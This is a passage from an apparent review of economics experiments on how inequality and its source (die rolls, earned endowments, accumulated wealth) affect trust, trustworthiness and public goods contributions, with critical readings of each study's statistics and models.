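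The theory also implies that the share returned rises more steeply with the amount received when the trustee started out poorer than the trustor. The correlation between the amount received and the share returned was about 0.5 in the unequal pairs and indistinguishable from zero in the equal ones. This is better evidence for inequality aversion than the Valencia experiment, in which the trustor's endowment made no significant difference to returns.

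Lucky trustees returned 43 per cent of what they received, compared with 32 per cent for trustees who had 21 points from the start (p = 0.047). The p-value rises to 0.094 after correcting for four comparisons, so the evidence for this difference is weaker. Lucky trustees also received less, and multiplying the averages suggests that both groups returned 10 or 11 points. The smaller sums probably don't explain the larger share, because among trustees who had 21 points from the start, the share returned did not depend on the amount received.

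Trustors sent lucky trustees 7.80 points, compared with 11.13 for trustees who had 21 from the start (p = 0.002), a difference that remains significant after the correction. For each point sent, lucky trustees returned about 1.29 on average, trustees with 21 from the start returned 0.96, and both groups of poorer trustees returned less than 0.70. Trustors therefore sent the least to the only partners who were, on average, profitable to trust. Bejarano and colleagues infer that trustors did not foresee how lucky trustees would behave, but they did not ask trustors what they expected.

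### Reference points

Standard inequality aversion cannot produce a difference between the two kinds of trustee with 21 points. Bejarano and colleagues use a version in which a player's satisfaction is her own payoff minus d times the square of the gap between the two payoffs, where d measures her dislike of inequality. The trustee's best choice, if it lies between nothing and the whole tripled sum, is

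return = 2 × sum sent + (trustee's endowment − trustor's endowment)/2 − 1/(8d)

The first two terms give the return that equalises payoffs. The last term is the amount the trustee keeps because closing a small gap is not worth the money. When both endowments are 21, the middle term is zero. Only the final endowments enter the formula, so the result is the same whether the trustee began with 21 points or won 14 of them.

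To account for the source of the money, the researchers assume that people judge an outcome against a reference point, here their starting endowment. A trustee who moves from 7 to 21 feels a gain of 14 on top of the money itself. If h is the weight he puts on that feeling, he acts as if he had 14h more points and returns 7h more. He feels richer than a partner who holds the same amount, so he shares more.

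The results favour the trustee's starting endowment as the reference point over the endowment he expected before the roll, which was 14, halfway between 7 and 21. If he compared his endowment with 14, an even number would feel like a loss of 7 and an odd number like a gain of 7. Unlucky trustees should then return less than trustees who had 7 from the start, by at least as much as lucky trustees exceed those who had 21. But unlucky trustees returned only 2 percentage points less, while lucky ones returned 11 points more. The reported spread of returns implies that each of these differences is uncertain by 8 or 9 points either way.

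Evidence from random losses gives less support to the theory. In *Do negative random shocks affect trust and trustworthiness?*, Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara (2018) gave trustees the same endowment as trustors, which a die roll could then reduce. Trustees who ended up poorer returned less, but it did not matter whether they had lost money or started with less. With data added later, trustees whose endowment fell from 21 to 7 returned 18 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for those who started with 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If anything, the gain had a larger effect than the loss, whereas reference-point theories usually assume that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size.

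A lucky trustee may have other reasons to return more. Winning could put him in a good mood, and earlier experiments have linked good moods to generosity. He might also give some credit to the trustor, who watched the die and filled in the card reporting his win. The design can't separate these explanations from one based on a reference point.

Trustors' behavior is harder to explain. They did not send more to poor trustees than to those with 21 points, as they would if they expected nothing back and wanted to reduce inequality. Nor did they send the most to lucky trustees, as they would if they wanted a profit and understood how trustees behave. Bejarano and colleagues suggest that trustors interpret the die in whatever way excuses keeping their money. When a trustee has just won 14 points, the trustor can tell herself that he has already had enough. In the 2018 experiment, trustors sent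 less to trustees who had lost money to the die than to those who were poor from the start, and the researchers suggest that the excuse there was that a trustee who has just lost money will return little. Because this explanation fits a fall in trust after both good and bad luck, it is hard to refute without asking trustors what they believe.

### A random loss for the trustor

In a companion experiment, the die affected the trustor instead. For *Trust and trustworthiness after negative random shocks*, Bejarano, Gillet and Rodriguez-Lara (2021) recruited 402 students at the same university and gave every trustee 21 points. Some trustors had 21 or 7 points from the start, while others started with 21 and lost 14 if the die showed an even number.

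| Trustor's endowment | How she came to have it | Average share sent | Average share of tripled sum returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | From the start | 53% | 32% |
| 7 | From the start | 64% | 45% |
| 21 | Kept after the die | 40% | 33% |
| 7 | Cut from 21 by the die | 60% | 49% |

Trustors with 7 points sent a larger share of their points than trustors with 21, both without the die (p = 0.024) and with it (p = 0.004), although they sent fewer points in total (about 4, compared with 8 to 11). Bejarano and colleagues interpret the larger share as strategic, because poorer trustors could expect more in return. But trustors in Valencia also sent larger shares of smaller endowments when their partner was as poor as they were.

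Trustees returned more to poorer trustors (p = 0.046 without the die and 0.044 with it), again as inequality aversion predicts. When the trustor has 7 points and the trustee 21, a trustee who wants payoffs as equal as possible must return everything he receives, however much she sends. Eleven per cent of trustees did so when the trustor was poor from the start, and 19 per cent did when she had lost money through the die roll. No trustee did so in the equal pairs without the die.

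Whether trustors had lost money or started poor made no significant difference to how much they sent or how much trustees returned. Trustors who had lost money sent 60 per cent, while those who started poor sent 64 per cent (p = 0.40). Trustees returned 49 per cent to the first group and 45 per cent to the second (p = 0.52). Bejarano and colleagues had expected trustees to compensate trustors for their bad luck, because in their model the trustee takes the trustor's sense of loss into account. If people use reference points in this game, they may consider only their own.

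The results for unlucky trustors do not mirror those for lucky trustees, but the experiments also differ in design. One gives money to the trustee and removes inequality, while the other takes money from the trustor and creates it. The difference in trustworthiness is also uncertain, because the trustor's bad luck raised returns by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 12 points either way, which includes the 11-point rise among lucky trustees.

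One unexpected result does match, in that trustors who kept their 21 points after the die roll sent 40 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when there was no die (p = 0.015). The researchers speculate that these trustors feared trustees would see them as lucky and repay less. Trustees in fact returned the usual third.

A simpler possibility is that rolling a die makes trustors cautious. In both experiments, trustors sent a smaller share in every condition with the die than in the matching condition without it, though the difference was significant only when endowments were equal. In the gain experiment, they sent similar amounts to lucky and unlucky trustees (7.80 and 8.42, p = 0.89). If trustors objected to lucky partners in particular, we would expect these amounts to differ.

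The matching falls in trust are also less independent than they appear. The equal pairs without the die seem to be largely the same people in both papers, since they played at the same university over the same years, sent the same 53 per cent and got the same 32 per cent back. If this group was unusually trusting, both falls would be exaggerated. Bejarano and colleagues also ran the sessions with a possible gain after most of the sessions without a die. The comparison between lucky and unlucky trustees avoids both problems, because the die roll determined who was in which group.

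### Endowments earned by effort

None of these trustees had earned his advantage, because winning at dice takes no skill. Rodrigo-González, Caballer-Tarazona and García-Gallego (2021), in *Effects of Inequality on Trust and Reciprocity*, had 80 students at a Spanish university earn their endowments by counting the ones in grids of digits, adding three-digit numbers and answering general knowledge questions. Their combined scores set their endowments on a scale from 10 to 100 points, and the average was 57. They then played 12 rounds of the trust game, with a randomly drawn partner each time. In the baseline, another 80 students each received 50 points without working for them.

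The median trustor sent 13 per cent of her endowment in the effort condition and 20 per cent in the baseline, a highly significant difference. The estimated fall is about 11 percentage points in a regression that controls for past returns and the trustor's personality. The median trustee returned exactly what the trustor had sent in both conditions.

Trustors in the effort condition also sent larger shares to partners who had earned more than they did. The share rose by 0.12 percentage points for each point of the partner's advantage and fell by 0.09 for each point of the trustor's advantage, so a 30-point gap changed the share by about 3 or 4 percentage points. Rodrigo-González and colleagues suggest that a high score is a sign that someone is a good person to trust.

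The experiment can't show that effort caused either result. Endowments were earned and unequal in the effort condition but unearned and equal in the baseline, so inequality alone could have lowered trust. The preference for successful partners could also reflect the trustor's own endowment, because trustors with richer partners tend to be poor themselves, and poorer trustors send larger shares even when nobody has earned anything. A third condition that assigned the same unequal endowments at random would separate the effect of effort from the effects of inequality.

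The results for trustees also depend on how generosity is measured. Rodrigo-González and colleagues report that poorer trustees were more likely to return at least the sum that would equalise payoffs. Richer trustees, however, returned larger amounts. The equalising sum is smaller for poorer trustees. If a trustor with 80 points sends 10 to a trustee with 40, both hold 70 after the tripling, so even a trustee who returns nothing meets the standard.

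In *Inequality, fairness and social capital*, Fehr, Rau and colleagues (2020) created inequality that people were likely to see as unfair. Participants performed a task, were paid regardless of how well they did, and then played a trust game. In the working-paper version, they report that unfair inequality made people treat each other worse, but that it did not reduce trust or trustworthiness when the better-off person was not directly responsible for the worse-off person's outcome. This condition may also matter for the dice experiments, where neither player was responsible for the other's roll.

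### Luck, merit and votes to punish free riders

In *Luck or merit?*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) directly compared earned and random endowments using a public goods game. They recruited people in the United Kingdom online and formed 95 groups of four. Each group had two rich members, who had 80 tokens a round, and two poor members, who had 20. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and m was 0.5.

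Everyone first spent three minutes translating letters into numbers. In the merit condition, the two best performers in each group became rich. In the luck condition, the rich members were picked at random. In the uncertain condition, each rule had a 50% chance of applying, and members never learned which one did.

In 41 of the groups, members voted before each round on a fine of 0, 30, 60 or 80 per cent of the tokens each member kept. Nobody received the fines, and any positive fine also cost every member 4 tokens. A kept token was worth 0.7 after a 30 per cent fine and 0.4 after a 60 per cent fine, so only the two higher fines pushed its value below m and made contributing more profitable than keeping.

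The poor had the most to gain from a high fine. With no fine, they earned an average of 56 to 59 tokens a round, while the rich earned 91 to 96. With an 80 per cent fine, both groups earned 82 to 84.

| Source of endowments | Average fine the poor voted for | Average fine the rich voted for | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 41.9% | 24.8% | 0.006 |
| Merit | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.24 |
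| Uncertain | 33.6% | 29.3% | 0.46 |

Poor members voted for almost the same fine on average in the luck and merit conditions. The votes do not support the sharp contrast that Chaudhuri and colleagues draw. They conclude that the poor vote for strong punishment when chance made them poor but not when merit did, because the poor tolerate inequality that reflects merit. The gap between poor and rich votes did differ, partly because the rich voted for lower fines under luck, but a direct test finds no significant difference in this gap between luck and merit for any of the four fines. Groups adopted one of the two high fines in 29 to 31 per cent of rounds in all three conditions.

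Contributions provide somewhat better evidence. In groups that had adopted no fine or only the 30 per cent fine, poor members contributed 62 per cent of their endowment under luck, 78 per cent under merit and 82 per cent under uncertainty. The differences between luck and the other two conditions are significant (p = 0.04 and 0.01). The rich contributed between 52 and 56 per cent in every condition. Poor members seem to have been less willing to give more than their share when chance had made them poor. But in the 54 groups that could not vote on fines, the poor contributed about 70 per cent whatever the source of the inequality, so if the difference is real, it must depend on something about the voting.

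The source of participants' endowments again made no significant difference to how fair they rated them afterwards. Poor members of the voting groups rated luck at 3.18 on a five-point scale and merit at 3.08, which weakens an explanation based on perceived unfairness. However, they gave these ratings after ten rounds of play, which may have influenced their answers. The samples are also small, with 17 voting groups under luck and 12 in each of the other conditions, while the researchers calculated that they needed at least 88 groups to detect differences in votes. Only 212 of the 400 people who started the version with voting finished it, including those in groups with equal endowments.

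### How much the source matters

How much wealth each person holds affects trustworthiness more consistently than how they got it. In all three dice experiments, trustees returned less to a richer trustor or more to a poorer one, whether the gap existed from the start or came from the die roll. Luck had a mixed effect, since lucky trustees returned more but trustees did not compensate unlucky trustors. Merit changed what poor group members gave only when the group could vote on fines.

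Part of the disagreement arises because "luck" means different things in these experiments. Chaudhuri and colleagues use it for endowments that the experimenter assigns at random, which is how the students at Chapman got the endowments they had "from the start". The die adds a visible change in wealth, but it makes nobody more deserving. The Chapman experiments test whether people react to seeing wealth change, while the public goods experiment tests whether they react to whether it was earned. A null result on one question does not contradict a positive result on the other.

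Trustors at Chapman sent less after a die roll even when the roll had not affected their own money, while rich group members contributed about the same whether they got their position by chance or by performance. A trustor has to predict what one partner will do, whereas a group member decides how much to put in a shared pot. No experiment here has given trustors the same unequal partners twice, once with earned endowments and once with random ones, so whether people trust partners who earned their wealth more than partners who got it by luck remains an open question.

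## Trust over repeated rounds as earnings accumulate

In the trust games described so far, each decision began with a fresh endowment, so players could not invest what they had earned in earlier rounds. When earnings accumulate, people may decide whom to trust based on how wealthy others are, and those decisions then change the distribution of wealth.

### A small economy that grows through trust

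Greiner and colleagues had 128 students in Cologne play a trust game for 20 rounds in groups of eight. In eight of the groups, everyone started with 500 points. In the other eight, four members started with 200 points and four with 800. Each round, the computer paired the members at random, chose one of each pair as trustor, and showed them both players' current wealth. Players added each round's payoff to their wealth, which limited how much they could send in the next round.

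Nobody met the same partner twice in a row, and players did not know they were meeting only seven others. After 20 rounds, everyone went back to their starting endowment and played another 20. A die roll at the end decided which of the two runs counted for payment.

The experimenters multiplied the sum sent by only 1.2, and the trustee had to return at least 90 per cent of what the trustor had sent. A trustor who sent 100 points risked losing 10. The trustee received 120, had to return 90, and decided what to do with the remaining 30. This is equivalent to an ordinary trust game with tripling in which trustors can risk up to a tenth of their wealth. If every trustor always sent everything, a group's wealth would grow about sixfold over 20 rounds.

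The invented figures below show how one transfer under these rules changes a pair's total wealth and the way it is divided. The trustor always sends half her wealth.

| Trustor and trustee before | Sent | Returned | Trustor and trustee after | Total wealth | Gini of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 and 550 | 1,000 to 1,050 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 500 and 500 | 250 | 225 | 475 and 575 | 1,000 to 1,050 | 0 to 0.05 |
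| 800 and 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 and 280 | 1,000 to 1,080 | 0.30 to 0.24 |
| 200 and 800 | 100 | 100 | 200 and 820 | 1,000 to 1,020 | 0.30 to 0.30 |

A transfer always creates new wealth equal to a fifth of the sum sent, and the trustee's decision only determines who gets it. If the players start out equal, a transfer creates a gap unless the trustee returns exactly half of the gain. When they are unequal, a transfer from the richer player narrows the gap considerably, while a transfer from the poorer one widens it slightly in points. Since each player is equally likely to be the trustor, and rich trustors send more points, inequality tends to fall even if nobody wants to help the poor.

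### The course of trust and wealth

In the first run, trustors in the equal groups sent 68 per cent of their wealth in round 1 and 20 per cent in round 20. After the restart, they began at 77 per cent and ended at 15 per cent. Trustors in the unequal groups started lower, at roughly 44 per cent, but the share they sent changed little, rising slightly over the first run and falling slightly over the second.

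The difference in round 1 is only weakly significant (p < 0.1 in a one-sided test). It arose because trustors with 800 points sent a smaller share than trustors in the equal groups, while those with 200 sent about the same share. The averages divide all the points sent by all the points trustors held, so each rich trustor counts four times as much as a poor one. Trustors in Valencia also sent a smaller share when they had more points, even if their partner was just as rich, so the low initial trust in Cologne may have had little to do with inequality.

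Trustees in the unequal groups were at least as trustworthy as those in the equal groups. In the first run, 56 per cent of trustees in the unequal groups returned more than they had been sent, on average, compared with 34 per cent in the equal groups (p = 0.02). In the second run, the figures were 58 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Total wealth more than doubled in both kinds of group. In the first run, the equal groups were ahead until the last few rounds, when the unequal groups overtook them. In the second, the unequal groups took the lead after a few rounds, kept it, and finished with more than three times their starting wealth.

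The Gini coefficient rose from 0 in the equal groups and fell from 0.3 in the unequal ones. By round 20, the two types of group did not differ significantly in Gini in either run (p = 0.46 and 0.09). To test whether players had caused these changes deliberately, Greiner and colleagues simulated each group with the same pairings, but with every member sending and returning the group's average share for that round. In the unequal groups, the simulated Gini ended close to the real one, so the fall in inequality did not require deliberate redistribution. In the equal groups, the real Gini ended higher than the simulated one (p = 0.025 in the first run and 0.09 in the second), so differences in behavior added to the inequality that random pairing would have produced anyway.

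### Why trust fell in the equal groups

Greiner and colleagues' explanation is that players in the equal groups decided how much to trust by comparing wealth, while players in the unequal groups mostly did not. The table shows the share of wealth a trustor would send in round 10 of the first run, according to their main regression.

| Trustor's wealth, relative to group average | Trustee's wealth, relative to group average | Equal start | Unequal start |
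|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 49% | 55% |
| Half | One and a half times | 33% | 54% |
| One and a half times | Half | 31% | 55% |
| One and a half times | One and a half times | 38% | 56% |
| Half | Half | 93% | 55% |

After an equal start, trust was low wherever a rich player was involved, while after an unequal start wealth made almost no difference. The exact ranking of pairings after an equal start is uncertain, because an alternative regression in the paper's appendix implies that two rich players trusted each other least. But in both regressions, trust fell with the partner's wealth after an equal start and hardly at all after an unequal one.

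The same regression gives little support to the claim that initial inequality strongly reduces trust. Greiner and colleagues cite a large negative coefficient for the unequal groups, but that coefficient applies to two players with no wealth. For two players of average wealth, the regression implies a difference of about 5 percentage points in round 1, which disappears by round 5.

People may have treated rich partners differently in the two kinds of group because wealth was a sign of past conduct only in groups that started equal. A rich player in those groups must have become rich during the game, possibly by keeping other people's money. Players who had returned less did tend to be wealthier at the end of each ten-round stretch, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.48. Trustors could therefore use wealth to avoid or punish people who had exploited others. In the unequal groups, the correlations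 were between −0.05 and −0.24 and not significant, because a player with 1,000 points might have started with 800.

Trustors in the unequal groups did not hold back from enriching people who were already ahead, though inequality aversion might also have led them to do so. Greiner and colleagues suggest this is because people accept inequality from a fair lottery more readily than inequality from other people's unfair behaviour. In the version published in 2012, they conclude that both the level and the source of inequality matter.

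Some of the evidence does not fit the idea that trustors avoided rich partners because they expected to be exploited. If that expectation were right, rich trustees should have returned less, but the regression finds no effect of a trustee's wealth on the share he returned. The researchers point out that distrust may hide such an effect, since people whom nobody trusts earn less. Suspicion of the rich also does not explain why rich trustors sent less. They may have done so because they had more points at stake and because trustees returned less to them.

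Trustors in the equal groups may also have become discouraged, since most partners returned less than the trustors had sent. The restart is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because trust rose above its original level once everyone had 500 points again. But the restart also gave people a new chance to build up wealth. Randomly changing some players' wealth halfway through a run would show whether comparing wealth causes trust to fall.

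### Accumulated earnings in other games

In another condition of their 12-round trust game, Rodrigo-González and colleagues still gave players 50 points each round but also told them how much their partner had earned so far. A partner's lead of 100 points lowered the share trustors sent by about 3 percentage points, while a trustor's own lead made no significant difference. This agrees with the Cologne result about rich partners. Yet the median trustor sent 40 per cent of the endowment, compared with 20 per cent in the baseline, so comparing earnings does not necessarily reduce trust overall.

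Other experiments support the idea that people tolerate inequality caused by chance. *Self-serving dictators and economic growth* (Haile, Sadrieh and Verbon, 2008) found that high inequality reduced cooperation in a growing economy when one player had chosen it, but not when it arose by chance. Xu's survey also concludes that inequality has much weaker effects when it comes purely from luck and raises no obvious concerns about fairness.

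However, differences in earnings that arise from luck can be harmful. *Do Economic Inequalities Affect Long-Run Cooperation & Prosperity?* (Camera, Deck and Porter, 2019) reports an experiment with 256 people in groups of four. In each round, two members of each group were randomly chosen as donors and the other two were recipients. If a donor helped, she earned nothing and her recipient earned 25 points. If she refused, she earned 6 points and her recipient earned 4. Each game lasted at least 15 rounds, and from round 15 on, each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. Some players had been recipients more often than others, but this did not affect anyone's opportunities in later rounds.

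Donors helped 57 per cent of the time in the baseline, when they knew nothing about other people's luck. They helped 48 per cent of the time when they could see how often each member had been a recipient (p = 0.06), and 50 per cent when they saw accumulated earnings instead, which was not significantly different from the baseline. The effect of seeing past luck was clearer among donors who had not yet seen anyone refuse to help. These donors helped 78 per cent of the time in the baseline and 55 per cent when past luck was visible.

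Unlucky donors were the least willing to help lucky recipients, but when accumulated earnings were visible, they were only about 3 percentage points less likely to help a lucky recipient than an unlucky one (p = 0.05). Camera and colleagues thus found some resentment of advantages that nobody had gained unfairly. But their donors gave up money with no direct return from the recipient, so the result concerns willingness to help more than trust.

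### Growing and shrinking endowments

In the Cologne experiment, wealth grew only if people trusted one another, so the experiment cannot show whether growth itself makes people more trusting. D'Amato, O'Higgins and Stimolo (2019), in *The Giver as a General in Her Fortunes*, instead raised or lowered endowments directly. They had 144 students at the University of Salerno play two trust games, each with a different partner. In the first, everyone had 25 tokens, worth €7.50. For the second, they split the students into three conditions of 48 and gave them unequal endowments. Nothing carried over between the games, and players did not learn what their partners had done until the end.

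In both games, trustors could send up to 10 tokens, which the experimenters tripled. Trustees stated in advance how much they would return for each possible transfer. Players knew their own endowment and how endowments were distributed in their condition, but not their partner's endowment. In the first game, trustors sent 41 per cent of the 10 tokens and trustees returned 38 per cent of the tripled sum.

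| Condition | Endowments in the second game (a third of players each) | Change in share of the 10 tokens sent | Change in tokens returned per token sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 25, 30 or 35 | +4 points (p = 0.45) | −0.18 (p = 0.06) |
| Steady | 20, 25 or 30 | −11 points (p = 0.08) | −0.18 (p = 0.02) |
| Decline | 15, 20 or 25 | −11 points (p = 0.003) | −0.21 (p = 0.06) |

The steady condition introduces inequality without changing the average endowment. Trustors there sent about one token less than before. The growth and decline conditions were both unequal, so comparing them shows the effect of the average endowment. Trust was 15 percentage points higher under growth (p = 0.005), while trustworthiness hardly differed (p = 0.87). D'Amato and colleagues conclude that inequality lowers both trust and trustworthiness, and that growth raises trust enough to cancel inequality's effect on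 trust. Returns fell enough to matter to trustors, who would have gained about 16 per cent on their transfers in the first game and roughly broken even in the second.

The published version of *On inequality, growth and trust* (D'Amato, O'Higgins and Stimolo, 2021) states that inequality harms trust most in a recession. Its averages don't support this, because trust fell by 11 points in both the steady and the declining condition. The fall was larger under decline only among the poorest third, at 20 points compared with 16, and each of these figures comes from fewer than ten trustors. The experiment also had no condition in which everyone's endowment grew or shrank equally, so it cannot show whether inequality has a different effect in good times and bad.

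The effect of inequality is also less certain than the effect of growth, because everyone played the equal game first. If people tend to send or return less in a second game, that would look like an effect of inequality. Comparing growth with decline avoids this problem, but those two conditions also differed in relative inequality. The gap between the richest and poorest players was always 10 tokens, which is a larger fraction of a smaller average endowment, so the Gini coefficient was about 0.07 under growth, 0.09 in the steady condition and 0.11 under decline.

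D'Amato and colleagues attribute most of the effects to players at the bottom of the distribution. But in the steady and declining conditions, these players had also just lost 5 or 10 tokens. We can separate rank from loss by comparing the players who still had 25 tokens and so had lost nothing. They were the poorest under growth, the middle group in the steady condition and the richest under decline. Trustors in these groups sent 8, 13 and 1 points less than before, which shows no consistent effect of rank. The trustees among them did not change their returns significantly either. Losing money may therefore have mattered more than being poorer than others, although the groups are too small to be sure.

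Final holdings were more unequal than in the first game in the steady and declining conditions, with Gini coefficients 0.05 to 0.06 higher, but did not differ significantly under growth. The endowments had differed by more, with Ginis of 0.09 and 0.11 compared with 0 in the first game, so the difference between equal and unequal conditions shrank during play, as it did in Cologne. D'Amato and colleagues nevertheless describe the higher final Ginis as inequality breeding further inequality.

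### What a single round cannot reveal

In round 1 of the Cologne experiment, the equal groups were more trusting, but by round 20 the unequal groups had overtaken them and were at least as rich. One-shot games with fixed endowments can measure people's first reaction to inequality, but not whether it lasts.

They also don't show how much small differences in trust add up. Under the Cologne rules, if trustors hold half a group's wealth and send half of it, the group's wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. If they send a quarter, it grows by 2.5 per cent. The difference is small after one round, but after 20 rounds the more trusting group has 2.7 times its starting wealth and the other has 1.6 times.

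One-shot experiments with randomly assigned endowments can test whether people dislike inequality itself, but not whether they distrust those who have profited from it. Repeated games can test for this distrust, but their results are harder to interpret. After the first round in the Cologne experiment, for example, rich and poor players differed in past behavior as well as wealth.

Expectations about future wealth could also affect trust. In *Current Inequality, Future Prospects, and Trust*, Stimolo and Stringhi (2026) compared the effect of a smaller gap now with the effect of a chance to escape poverty later. Their 240 participants played two blocks of ten rounds. Trustors always had 6 units and either stayed out or trusted, as in Stringhi's earlier game. Poor trustees had 2 units in the control condition and 4 in another. In a third condition, they had 2 units and a 50 per cent chance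 of having 10 in the second block.

In the first block, trustors trusted poor partners 42 per cent of the time in the control condition, 56 per cent when the gap was smaller and 38 per cent when the partner might become rich. Poor trustees shared 34, 50 and 35 per cent of the time in those three conditions. A smaller current gap raised both trust and trustworthiness, but the prospect of becoming rich had no visible effect.

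The size of the temptation to take may explain part of this result. Taking always earned a trustee 2 units more than sharing, so sharing meant giving up a third of the payoff for someone with 2 units (4 instead of 6) but only a fifth for someone with 4 (8 instead of 10). A poor trustee therefore gave up a smaller fraction by sharing when the wealth gap was smaller. The change of fortune in Stimolo and Stringhi's experiment also depended entirely on chance, whereas players in Cologne could improve their position by trusting others or by keeping what others sent them.

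## Twenty-four public goods experiments with rich and poor members

Most of the trust experiments compared equal endowments with one or two unequal distributions, so they give little idea of whether a large gap does more harm than a small one. Similarly, a typical public goods experiment compares equal groups with groups at a single level of inequality, because each further level requires many more participants. In a working paper from April 2025, Suchon and Théroude got around this by pooling individual decisions from 24 published experiments that used different levels of inequality.

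### Pooling the experiments

Suchon and Théroude found 113 papers by searching two databases and asking a mailing list of experimental economists for suggestions. They accepted a paper if it reported new data in an academic journal, used a linear public goods game with m between 1/N and 1, and had at least one condition with unequal endowments. Participants also had to play for real money, without deception, in groups of three or more. Thirty papers qualified. Five teams never replied to requests for their data and one no longer had it, which left 24 experiments with 118 treatments (experimental conditions), 2,064 groups, 7,650 participants and 58,878 decisions.

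The rule on group size excludes pairs, in which each player can reward or punish the other directly. The restriction to linear games excludes games such as threshold games, because contributing in them can be profitable and so isn't a clear sign of cooperation.

Suchon and Théroude analyzed individual decisions, whereas many meta-analyses combine one summary result from each study. This let them define rich and poor the same way in every experiment and adjust for m, group size, the number of rounds and whether punishment was available. They call members rich if their endowment is above their group's median and poor otherwise, so in a group with endowments of 20, 50 and 80 points, the member with 50 counts as poor.

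The Gini coefficients of the endowments range from 0 to 0.51, and no single experiment was designed to cover that whole range. Suchon and Théroude describe the effect of the size of inequality as causal. A causal interpretation is reasonable for the difference between rich and poor members of the same group, since chance usually determined who was rich. It is less secure for differences between levels of inequality, because the experimenters chose the levels, and experiments with large gaps may differ from the others in ways the adjustments don't account for. Only one of the 24 experiments had an average Gini above 0.33. It had 900 participants, an average Gini of 0.45 and no equal groups, so the estimates for high inequality probably depend heavily on it.

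### What rich and poor members gave

Equal groups contributed 58.6 per cent of their endowments on average and unequal groups 45.6 per cent (p = 0.001). Poor members gave 55.3 per cent of their endowment, close to the 58 per cent that members of equal groups gave (p = 0.39). Rich members gave 43.2 per cent, significantly less than both poor members and members of equal groups.

These averages partly reflect differences between experiments, since eight of the 24 had no equal groups. Regressions that adjust for the design give a similar result. At a Gini of 0.25, they imply that rich members give about 14 percentage points less than members of equal groups. Poor members give 2 or 3 points less, which could easily be due to chance.

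The next table shows the shares that Suchon and Théroude's main regression predicts as inequality grows. The last two columns convert these shares into points for a hypothetical group of two rich and two poor members whose endowments average 100.

| Gini | Share given by the poor | Share given by the rich | Endowments in the invented group (poor, rich) | Points from each poor member | Points from each rich member |
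|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% | 87.5 and 112.5 | 49 | 59 |
| 0.125 | 55% | 49% | 75 and 125 | 41 | 61 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% | 50 and 150 | 27 | 62 |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% | 10 and 190 | 5 | 58 |

The gap between the shares given by the rich and the poor grows from about 4 percentage points to 20. The share given by the rich falls by 22 points, while the share given by the poor falls by 6, which is not a statistically significant change.

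Suchon and Théroude attribute the harm to "the disengagement of the rich", but the calculation in points suggests a slightly different description. A rich member of the invented group gives about 60 points at every level of inequality, so she keeps almost all of the extra money she gets as inequality rises. Poor members would have contributed about half of the money that moves to the rich, so the group's total contribution falls from 54 to 32 per cent of its endowments.

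### Which parts of the result hold up

Suchon and Théroude repeated the analysis on several parts of the data. The table shows the change in the share given, in percentage points, when the Gini rises by 0.1.

| Decisions in unequal groups | Poor | Rich | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.5 | −5.7 | < 0.001 |
| Without punishment | −0.5 | −5.0 | < 0.001 |
| With punishment | −4.3 | −5.9 | 0.06 |
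| Endowments independent of earlier actions | +1.7 | −2.3 | < 0.001 |
| Endowments dependent on earlier actions | −4.4 | −6.3 | 0.002 |
| First round only | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.93 |
| Later rounds only | −1.4 | −5.0 | < 0.001 |

The widening gap is the most robust finding. It also appears with eight other measures of inequality, with simpler statistical methods, and when the researchers leave out everyone who gave nothing or everything. It is weaker where members could punish one another.

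The safer conclusion is that the rich reduce their share more than the poor do, not that only the rich reduce it. Poor members also gave significantly less as inequality grew in games with punishment and in games where endowments depended on earlier actions, although each estimate comes from only six experiments. Even for all decisions together, the 95 per cent range for the poor runs from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of nearly 3.

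When endowments depend on earlier actions, people who hold back can become rich. Rich members will then give less even if wealth has no effect on anyone's behaviour. The Cologne trust experiment had a similar problem, because players could become rich by keeping other people's money. This problem cannot fully explain the widening gap in giving between rich and poor members, because the gap also widens when endowments don't depend on earlier actions. In that part of the data, the share given by the poor rises slightly with inequality (p < 0.1).

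In the first round, the gap does not widen with inequality, so people apparently don't start out believing that the very rich owe a smaller share than the moderately rich. The pattern seems to develop during play, perhaps because of how players respond to one another's contributions. However, the first-round estimates are fairly uncertain because they use only about a ninth of the decisions.

The pool contains only published work, so experiments with unwelcome results could be missing. Suchon and Théroude tested for this by checking whether small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than precise ones, and found no significant tendency. Only 16 experiments were available for comparing equal and unequal groups, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias there.

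### The failed prediction of inequality aversion

Inequality aversion predicts that the rich will give the larger share. In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) derived this prediction for their own experiment and then tested it. They put 36 people into nine groups of four for ten rounds, with m = 0.5. In every round, two members of each group received 25 tokens and the other two received 50.

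To equalise payoffs, a member with 50 tokens must give 25 more tokens than a member with 25. Buckley and Croson's version of the theory compares each player with the group average. In this version, a rich member gives the extra 25 only if she dislikes being one token ahead of the average at least two thirds as much as she likes earning one token, and otherwise she gives nothing.

Poor members gave 1.6 tokens more than rich ones, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). As a share of their endowment, they gave 11 percentage points more, a highly significant difference. The regressions treat all 360 decisions as independent, although each person made ten, and this overstates the certainty of these results. But this experiment is not among the 24 in the pool, and its result is in the same direction as theirs.

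After each round, the experimenters also told players their earnings so far and the group average, hoping to make them compare themselves with others. This gave inequality aversion a good chance to affect giving, but players who had accumulated less than average still gave at least as many tokens as those who had accumulated more.

### A model in which people match shares

Suchon and Théroude propose a different account, in which people care about money and about giving roughly the share that others give. For a player who contributes a share s of her endowment, it can be written as

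satisfaction = money earned − t × (s − q)²

Here q is the average share she believes the others give, and t measures how much she minds departing from it (the original uses different letters). The penalty is small for slight departures and grows quickly for larger ones.

Contributing the same share costs a richer player more. With m = 0.5, a player with 30 points who gives half of them puts in 15 and gets 7.5 back, so she loses 7.5. A player with 10 points who gives half loses only 2.5. But in the model, both feel the same discomfort if they fall short of the others' share by, say, 10 percentage points. The richer player saves more for the same discomfort, so she falls further short.

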